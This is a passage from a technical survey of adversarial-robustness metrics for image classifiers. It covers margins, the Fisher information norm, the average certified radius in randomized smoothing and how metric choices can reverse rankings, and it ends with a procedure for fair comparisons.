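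Much of this correlation follows from how the gap is defined. A network with very low loss on attacked training images classifies almost all of them correctly. No network withstood the attack on more than 65% of test images, so any network that withstood it on all training images must have had a gap of at least 35 points. A network that fitted the attacked images poorly could not have a large gap. The correlation nearly disappears among networks with similar loss, which fits this explanation. The networks with high test robustness had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, rather than the lowest loss, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

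Input gradient length kept most of its correlation when the loss was held roughly fixed, and had the strongest correlation of any measure under that condition. Longer gradients went with smaller gaps, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found for the Jacobian norm. Novak and colleagues used test images, ordinary training and networks that all fitted their training data, whereas Kim and colleagues used training images and networks that fitted them to very different degrees. When a network has fitted an image with near certainty, the gradients of the loss and of the probabilities both shrink towards zero, so short gradients on training images can be a sign of overfitting. Matching the networks by loss on attacked images removes only part of that effect.

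For measured robustness itself, one result is more directly relevant. The local Lipschitz constant predicted accuracy under attack better than it predicted the gap.

The study also shows that correlations depend on which networks are compared. Earlier research had found that boundary thickness, an extension of the margin that uses adversarial examples, predicts the gap, but the correlation over all 1,344 networks was τ = −0.02. The earlier research had used a single training method, and when Kim and colleagues compared only networks trained that way, the correlation was strong again.

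Conversely, the combined data can show a trend that none of the groups has. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated τ in two ways, by varying one setting while fixing all the others, and by fixing one setting while varying the others. When they varied one setting at a time, τ was very unstable. For the number of attack steps, the average τ for the probability margin on unaltered images was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Some of that instability is unavoidable because this setting has only two values, so each τ comes from a single pair of networks and can only be 1 or −1.

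Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin measures and the length of the input gradient still correlated with the gap on all three datasets. The attack was weaker than current standard tests, so the robustness figures are probably somewhat too high. They chose this attack partly because stronger tests would have taken too much computation.

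### The Fisher information norm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed a sensitivity measure that covers all the class probabilities at once. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. For a small change δ to the input,

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ, with F(x) = Σ p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ, summed over the classes k.

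F is the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, ‖F(x)‖, measures how quickly the probabilities change in the direction where they change fastest. A smaller value is supposed to mean a more robust prediction.

For two classes this has a simple form. If p is the top probability and s is the gradient length of the logit margin, then

‖F(x)‖ = p(1 − p)s².

For the linear classifier, this is 0.105 × 16, or about 1.7. Doubling the weights lowers it to about 1.1, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to about 0.000003, although the boundary hasn't moved. Zhang and colleagues regard the weighting by confidence as an advantage, because a confident prediction indicates a stable region. But the weighting also lets a network get an excellent score by being overconfident.

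They summarize a test set by the average of ‖F(x)‖ and the average of 1/‖F(x)‖. The table gives their results for four CIFAR-10 networks. The attack columns give the success rates, in percent, of the Carlini–Wagner attack and a 20-step gradient attack.

| Network | Average of ‖F‖ (lower is better) | Average of 1/‖F‖ (higher is better) | Carlini–Wagner success | Gradient attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
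| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3 | 56.0 |

The two averages rank ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, an image transformer, in opposite orders. The average of 1/‖F‖ matches the order of the Carlini–Wagner results exactly, while the average of ‖F‖ has one pair reversed, which gives a τ of 0.67. Against the gradient attack, τ is 0.67 for the average of 1/‖F‖ and 0.33 for the average of ‖F‖. Four networks have 24 possible orders, so a measure unrelated to robustness would match the order for a given attack exactly about 4% of the time. The chance of at least one such match is higher here because the comparison included several measures and attacks.

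A few images can dominate the average of 1/‖F‖. If one image out of 500 has a value of 300,000, it adds 600 to the average. This may explain the huge figure for VGG16, since 1/‖F‖ grows very large when a network's confidence is close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues also derived a theoretical ranking from upper limits on how much each architecture can amplify a change. It puts ViT-B-16 first, followed by ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. They describe the experiments as largely consistent with this ranking, but VGG16, third in theory, came first on both averages and under both attacks. Lipschitz bounds computed by multiplying layer limits were also very loose, so ranking architectures by such products is weak evidence.

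Users who see only probabilities can estimate the measure by moving the input a tiny step forwards and backwards along a random direction and comparing the log probabilities. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this gave 0.0032, while the version with gradients gave 0.73, more than 200 times as much. On medical images the factor was about 1,000. The gap arises because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never point close to the steepest one, which is also why random noise rarely crosses a nearby flat boundary. The output-only version therefore measures the effect of typical changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues report that the two versions agree, in the sense that both put the same two data sets in the same order.

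### Mean radius, scaled margins and network width

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use measures that avoid the problem of scale. Their *class stability* is the average robustness radius over the data. Their *normalized co-stability* is the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score. Multiplying the score by 10 changes neither. For two classes with a single score, the Lipschitz bound makes the scaled margin at most the radius at every input, so normalized co-stability can never exceed class stability.

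They prove a link between the average radius and the size of a network. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates and p the number of parameters, or more exactly the logarithm of the number of classifiers the network could represent. Suppose a network's training error is lower, by at least some fixed amount, than the lowest error that any classifier of its type achieves on new data. It must then have fitted some of the noise in the labels. If the inputs are suitably spread out and d is large, its average radius is, with high probability, at most a constant times

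√( p / (n·d) ).

With only about as many parameters as examples, the limit shrinks like 1/√d. To fit the data this closely and keep the radius from shrinking, the parameter count p has to grow in proportion to n·d, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so this figure illustrates how the requirement scales and isn't a target for designers. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a large network will be robust.

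The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Every network reached at least 99% training accuracy. Each radius was estimated by attacking at increasing distances until the label changed. In the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the average radius and the scaled margin both rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, but the size of the weights did not. The average radius also rose with width in networks whose units jump between two values, where the scaled margin isn't available because these networks have no Lipschitz constant.

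These trends are based on few data points. The plots for eight-layer networks include only four widths because the narrowest network didn't reach 99%. Test accuracy was only around 50%. Width was also the only thing that changed, so any quantity that grows with width, including the number of parameters, would have followed the same trend. The experiments agree with the theory, but they can't show that the average radius predicts test accuracy among networks of the same width.

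### How the choice of networks shapes a correlation

A measure that only detects which networks had adversarial training can still reach a τ of about 0.53. Suppose a study includes ten ordinary networks and ten trained on adversarial examples, and the measure is always higher for the second group but ranks networks at random within each group. Of the 190 pairs of networks, 100 mix the two groups, and the measure orders all of these the same way as measured robustness. In the other 90, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so τ is about 100/190.

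Kim and colleagues found something similar. One of their measures is the size of the weight changes that a network can tolerate without losing much accuracy. When calculated on attacked images, this measure had a τ of 0.59 with the gap, which they attribute to its ability to separate robust from non-robust networks. Among networks with similar loss, τ was −0.19.

Excluding networks can have a similar effect. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) studied effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which changing the weights affects the loss. It requires the weights and labelled data, so it isn't an output measure. They found that networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. In a comparison of training methods, after they removed outliers, mostly poorly trained models, a straight line explained at least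 73% of the variation for each of three architectures. Across architectures, the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on the CIFAR benchmarks departed from the trend. Khachaturov and Mullins say the results don't establish causation.

According to von Berg and colleagues, an earlier study of more than forty complexity measures found that the margin was one of the few that consistently correlated with generalization, while many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that average scores like that study's can hide serious errors. It used 1.6 million ranking tests to check whether each of 24 measures ranked networks correctly in every experimental setting. None did across CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs, although some were reliable in 90% of the settings for the house numbers alone.

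Another test is to make small changes to training that barely affect performance on new data. If a measure changes a lot, it is tracking something other than performance. *Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) recommends this kind of audit because it is otherwise hard to tell whether a measure reflects a causal relationship.

Even if a correlation passes these checks, it was found in networks whose developers weren't trying to improve the measure. Developers who do try can raise the logit margin by scaling up the last layer, lower the Jacobian norm by making the network overconfident, or flatten the gradients by rounding the inputs, all without moving the decision boundary by more than a rounding step.

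## Comparing whole classifiers: averages, curves and combined reports

To compare classifiers, a tester usually combines the radii, margins or flip rates measured at many inputs into one result. The method of combining them can change which classifier ranks higher.

Suppose a tester certifies two classifiers on the same four images. Classifier X labels all four correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.4. Classifier Y mislabels one image and has certified radii of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on the others. Y has the larger average certified radius (ACR), 0.45 against 0.40, even though its wrong label counts as a radius of zero. X has the higher accuracy and the larger minimum radius, and both have a median radius of 0.4.

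Plotting certified accuracy against the radius shows where each classifier is better. At radius 0.3, X has 100% and Y has 50%. At radius 0.5, X has 0% and Y still has 50%. The ACR is the area under this curve:

ACR = ∫ (certified accuracy at radius r) dr, from r = 0 upwards.

This is because an image with a certified radius of 0.6 counts towards the certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.6. Y's curve is at 75% up to radius 0.2, 50% from 0.2 to 0.6 and 25% from 0.6 to 1.0, so the area under it is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45.

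If one classifier's curve is at least as high as another's at every radius, its mean, median and minimum radius are at least as large. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the summary gives to each radius. The ACR weights all radii equally, so certifying another 10% of images between radii 1.4 and 1.5 raises it as much as doing so between 0 and 0.1. X is still the better choice for a user who expects changes no larger than 0.3.

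### What the average certified radius rewards

The ACR became a standard way to compare training methods for randomized smoothing. Sun and colleagues, who criticize the metric, surveyed papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customized the base model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten used the ACR, and seven of those eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

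Their most striking result is that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an ACR above any chosen value. If a test set has K equally common classes, this classifier is right on one image in K, and noise never changes its label. With n votes and failure probability α, its ACR is

(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

which grows without limit as n increases. The growth is very slow, however. For two classes and σ = 1, an ACR of 3 takes about 7 billion votes per image. (The proof prints the fraction for the required number of votes upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

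Raising σ is a much easier way to inflate the ACR. With the usual 100,000 votes, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38σ on CIFAR-10, or 0.76 at σ = 2. This equals the best ACR Sun and colleagues report for a trained network at σ = 0.5, but the constant classifier is only 10% accurate.

The number of votes can also reverse a ranking. In this example, a test set has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same label, and the other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9.

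| Votes per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 votes, falls behind at 100, and is ahead at 200 votes and above. The other classifier's ACR cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28, but the constant classifier's reaches 1.91 with 100,000 votes, even though it mislabels half the inputs.

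The constant classifier does so well because the certified radius rises steeply when p_A is close to 1. The slope of the short formula is

dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. With 100,000 votes, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds the same amount, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing. A training method can therefore gain a lot of ACR from images that the network already handles almost perfectly.

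To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that concentrates on easy images. It starts with ordinary training on Gaussian noise. Partway through, it discards the images with low p_A, which at σ = 0.5 removed a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. It then trains on images with large radii more often, and replaces random noise with nearby noise of the same length that makes the network fail.

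The table compares it with Gaussian training and with confidence-aware training (CAT-RS), the earlier method with the highest ACR. All three use σ = 0.5, and the columns after the ACR give certified accuracy in percent at each radius.

| Training method | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
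| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The new method raised the ACR by 35% over Gaussian training but lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 9.4 percentage points. If we draw straight lines between the published points, the two curves cross near radius 0.35. The new method loses about 0.017 of ACR below the crossing and gains about 0.215 above it, so the fall in accuracy barely affects the ACR.

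Most of that fall came with the deliberately chosen noise. With only the discarding of hard images and the reweighting, the network had an ACR of 0.672 and an accuracy of 68.5% at radius 0, almost the same as with Gaussian training.

The new method's lead of 0.003 over CAT-RS is too small to matter much. Its ACR averaged 0.7587 over three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0011.

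### Curves and vote distributions

Sun and colleagues recommend dropping the ACR, but they also say the field has made real progress at large radii. They suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, whichever σ achieves it, when every study uses the same number of votes and the same α. The next table presents their CIFAR-10 results this way, using σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Training method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
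|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

Gaussian training now leads only at radius 0. It led at radius 0.25 in the previous table because both networks used σ = 0.5, which is a poor choice for such a small radius. With σ = 0.25, the new method leads at that radius by 2.4 points.

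But each row of this table combines several networks. The network that reaches 76.6% at radius 0 can't certify anything at radius 1, and the one with 20.6% at radius 2 is only 42.0% accurate. The table is a fair way to compare training methods, but a user who will run a single network needs that network's own curve.

When the number of votes varies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated from many votes, such as 100,000. For each p between 0.5 and 1, the tester reports the share of images with p_A of at least p. Only votes for the correct label must count, since otherwise a confident mistake would look like robustness.

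Other people can then work out the certified accuracy for their own number of votes and α without running the network. For example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 votes and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. The new method's network reaches that value on 31.6% of images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the expected certified accuracy is 36.5%.

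If one network has the larger share at every p, it is better at that σ for any number of votes. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another training method, at every p. None of the methods beats Gaussian training at every p, because Gaussian training always has the largest share for p between 0.5 and about 0.65. When neither network has the larger share throughout, the comparison has no overall winner.

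### Weighting inputs by difficulty

Summaries of the radius also depend on which images are in the test set. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out that even a perfect classifier has small radii at images near the border between two classes. A test set with many such images therefore has a low mean radius, and removing a single image can change the minimum.

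They propose dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the image is. It comes from the cross-entropy loss ℓ, which is −log p if the classifier gives the correct class probability p:

g(ℓ) = −log(e^ℓ − 1) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

With two classes, g(ℓ) is the logit margin of a correctly classified image. The robustness score is the average of r(x)/g(ℓ(x)) over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero.

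The linear classifier from the opening section has a weight vector of length 4, so an image with a logit margin of 2 has a radius of 0.5, and one with a margin of 6 has a radius of 1.5. The ratio of radius to margin is 0.25 for these and all other correctly classified images, so the score doesn't depend on how many easy images the tester includes.

Giraudon and colleagues claim that, for deep networks, the radius rises approximately linearly with g(ℓ). Judging by the rank correlations between margins and radii, this seems to hold much better for some networks than for others.

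A more basic problem is that the score depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the linear classifier's weights and constant leaves every radius unchanged but halves the score to 0.125. Giraudon and colleagues require that, of two equally accurate classifiers, the one whose correctly labelled points all lie farther from the boundary never scores lower. Dividing by g(ℓ) can violate this requirement, since a radius of 1.0 with a margin of 8 gives 0.125, while a radius of 0.5 with a margin of 2 gives 0.25.

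Rescaling the weights 1/g(ℓ) to add up to 1 removes the dependence on logit scale. But for a linear classifier that labels every image correctly, the result is then the harmonic mean of the radii, which again depends on the choice of images. A simpler remedy is to group the images by the loss of a separate reference model and report each classifier's radii within each group, so that both classifiers are compared on the same easy and hard images.

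### Rankings that change with the noise

The ranking of two classifiers can change even when the images stay the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a standard image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts attributes people can understand, such as a bird's wing colour, and then derives the label from them. Both models used the same 50-layer network to process the images.

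An image generator produced the test images, so the researchers could change an image either by adding noise to the generator's numerical code or by switching individual concepts on or off. They kept only images to which both models gave the same label, and they treated that label as correct.

The table shows their smoothing results for 200 bird species, with Gaussian noise added to the generator's code. The mean radius covers only correctly classified images on which the vote was clear enough for a certificate. The last two columns multiply this mean by the accuracy, so all other images count as zero, as in the ACR.

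| σ | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, concept | Mean radius, standard | Mean radius, concept | Product, standard | Product, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 | 0.079 | 0.068 |

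At σ = 0.01 the concept model is more accurate, but the standard model has the larger mean radius. At the other noise levels the standard model is better on both measures. The mean radius is largest at σ = 0.30, partly because the average leaves out failures, which make up more than a third of the images at that level. If failures are counted as having zero radius, the mean is largest at σ = 0.10 for both models.

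The models can rank differently when the noise switches concepts. In a task with 20 classes, many of them similar, the concept model's certified radius averaged 0.91 changed concepts when each concept flipped with probability 0.10, against 0.83 for the standard model. At a flip probability of 0.20, the standard model had the larger average, 2.60 against 2.58, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between groups of images. The concept model also did better under attacks on the generator's code, but worse under attacks on the concepts.

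On an easier task with ten classes, both models had a certified radius of 2.46σ at most of the noise levels. That is the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify at a failure probability of 0.1%. The tie therefore comes from the number of votes, and more votes might have separated the models.

Zhang and colleagues also show why a study with many comparisons needs a statistical correction. They measured flip rates on bird images under nine kinds and sizes of perturbation, using five random groups of 200 images for each. The concept model's predictions flipped more often in all nine cases, with a p-value below 0.05 in each.

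They then applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The only difference that remained significant was with five concepts switched, where the concept model flipped on 80.1% of images and the standard model on 77.7%. This result still needs some caution because the groups could share images and so were not fully independent.

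### Dividing the margin by its slope

Combining the margin with the sensitivity removes the problem of logit scale. Near an input x, a small change δ turns the margin m(x) into approximately m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ. The change that brings this to zero fastest runs directly against the gradient, and its length is

d(x) = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

For a linear classifier, this quotient is the exact robustness radius. With more than two classes, the tester calculates it for each rival class and takes the smallest value.

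For other classifiers, d(x) can be too large or too small. Suppose the margin at distance t along the steepest path is 2 − t − t². The margin starts at 2 and initially falls at a rate of 1, so d(x) is 2, but the margin reaches zero at t = 1. If the margin is instead 2 − 2t + 0.4t², then d(x) is 1, but the margin reaches zero at about t = 1.38.

One extra query can turn the estimate into an upper bound. The tester moves the input slightly farther than d(x) against the gradient and checks the label. If the label has changed, the robustness radius is at most the distance moved. If it hasn't, the estimate was too small along that path and the tester has to search farther.

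### Three classifiers at one input

In a hypothetical example, three two-class classifiers all label the same CIFAR-10 image correctly. A is linear, with a logit margin of 8 and a gradient length of 16. B is linear, with a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 2. C is the same as B except in a tiny pocket of misclassified inputs, the nearest of which is 0.05 from the image. The pocket doesn't affect the scores outside it or lie on the path from the image against the gradient. The noise level is σ = 0.25.

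| Measure at this image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability margin | 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient length | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Margin divided by gradient length | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flip rate | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Smoothing certificate, exact p_A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smoothing certificate, 100,000 votes | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Robustness radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

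Both of A's margins are larger than B's, although A's boundary is half as far away. B's flip rate is Φ(−1.0/0.25) = Φ(−4), or about 3 in 100,000. The finite-vote row assumes that each classifier labels 100,000 noisy copies, and that A gets 2,275 wrong and B gets 3 wrong.

C matches B on everything except the true radius, where it is the worst of the three. Random noise almost never hits C's pocket, as with the earlier one, and the certificates hold only for the smoothed version of C. A user who plans to query C directly would need a more thorough search to find the pocket, or an exact verification method that examines the weights.

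The first-order distance is also badly wrong if the tester calculates it from probabilities. With two classes, the probability margin is tanh(m/2), which flattens as the logit margin m grows. Dividing the probability margin by the length of its gradient gives 1.8 for B and 93 for A, so A would appear about 50 times as robust as B. A tester who sees only probabilities can avoid this error by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the top probability to the runner-up's. This equals the logit margin, because the softmax denominator cancels.

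### Composite scores

Some researchers combine measures into a score that cannot be interpreted directly as a distance. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) propose such a score in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Equally accurate models often disagree about individual inputs, and the score is meant to identify predictions that a person should check.

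For two classes and M models, let f_k(x) be the probability that model k gives to the first class, and let f̄(x) be the average of these. The method also draws S random points v_j at a fixed small distance from x, measured in the numerical representation that the models work with. The score is

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average over k and j of |f_k(x) − f_k(v_j)|.

The term |f̄(x) − ½| is half the probability margin of the average prediction, and the subtracted term measures how much the individual models' predictions change nearby. If the average probability is 0.85 and the predictions change by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. If they change by 0.25, it is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.25, only the second input would go to a person. (One formula in the paper reverses this rule, but its algorithm sends the low scores for review.)

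Banerjee and colleagues subtract the variability because a group of models can agree at x while each has a decision boundary nearby. They also prove that an input with a high score under all suitable models probably has a high score under a random sample of them. The probability of failure falls exponentially with M and S if the models' predictions are similar at x and change at a limited rate around it. The theorem concerns agreement between groups of models and gives no lower bound on a robustness radius.

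One experiment used 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The check missed about 40% of the model's errors with a single model, about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Adding more than about ten models made little difference. To run the check with access only to outputs, a user would need each model's separate probabilities and a way to perturb the representation that enters the models.

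Overconfidence can still inflate the score. For the image in the three-classifier example, A gives its label a probability of 0.9997 and B gives its label 0.88. Very small random changes hardly affect either probability, so the score is about 0.50 for A and 0.38 for B. The score ranks A first, as the margin alone does.

A composite can also describe a whole classifier. *RDI* (2025) proposes the Robustness Difference Index, which measures how tightly a network groups its inputs. For each test image, the tester records the vector of numbers from the network's feature layer. The calculation then has three steps:

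1. Group the images by predicted label and find the average vector, or centre, of each group.
2. Calculate the average distance from the images to the centre of their own group (IntraD) and the average distance from the group centres to their common average (InterD).
3. Return (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

The result lies between −1 and 1. If InterD is 6 and IntraD is 2, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. Multiplying all the vectors by 10 does not change the result. The index requires no attacks or correct labels, and *RDI* reports that computing it took on average one thirtieth of the time of an evaluation with a standard gradient attack.

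The paper also reports that its index correlates more strongly with attack success than an earlier index of the same kind. This evidence is limited by the small number of networks (six on most of the image benchmarks) and by the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack was allowed to change each pixel value by up to 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change a value by at most 0.025, a quarter of the limit. The measured success rates may therefore be too low.

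Distances between feature vectors also don't show how far the input has to move. B and C give identical outputs at every test image outside the pocket, so the index computed on those images is the same for both. It would still be the same if C had a pocket next to every test image. Any score that uses only the outputs at unaltered inputs has this limitation.

### A reporting procedure

These reversals suggest a procedure for comparing classifiers that keeps everything except the classifiers the same:

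1. State which classifier the user will query, the base classifier or the smoothed one, and which distance and sizes of change matter.
2. Choose the test inputs in advance and use the same ones for every classifier. If the comparison includes only inputs that all the classifiers label correctly, report how many inputs this excludes.
3. Measure distances before any rescaling inside the model. If a network begins by dividing all pixel values by 0.25, an l2 distance of 0.5 between images becomes 2.0 inside the network.
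4. Apply the same noise vectors to every classifier at each σ. Where each classifier has its own best σ, report those results separately.
5. Use the same number of votes, the same α and the same number of attack steps. State the largest radius that this number of votes could certify, so that readers can recognize a tie caused by the sampling limit.
6. Put the accuracy on unaltered inputs beside every robustness figure, and say how the averages treat wrong labels and abstentions.
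7. Give the certified accuracy at a range of radii, with an interval for the difference between classifiers. For a base classifier, give the distances found by attacks and describe them as upper bounds.

Testing both classifiers on the same inputs makes the interval in the last step much narrower. Suppose a tester certifies two classifiers at radius 0.5 on 1,000 images. Both succeed on 420 images, only the first succeeds on 50, only the second succeeds on 30, and neither succeeds on 500, so their certified accuracies are 47% and 45%. If the tester had used a separate random sample of 1,000 images for each classifier, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from −2.4 to 6.4 points.

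With the same images, only the 80 on which the classifiers differ contribute to the uncertainty. If b images favour the first classifier and c favour the second, the standard error for n images is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The standard error here is 0.9 percentage points and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7, so the first classifier's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of images. A tester who compares the classifiers at many radii needs a correction such as Holm's before calling any difference significant.

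Using the same noise vectors for both classifiers helps for the same reason. Suppose two classifiers have flip rates of 2.3% and 2.5% at an image, and every noise vector that flips the first also flips the second. With 10,000 separate draws for each classifier, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Sharing the draws reduces the standard error to about 0.04 percentage points.

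These intervals account for variation from the choice of images and noise, but not from the randomness of training. To compare training methods, the tester has to train several networks with each method and report how much the results vary across those networks.
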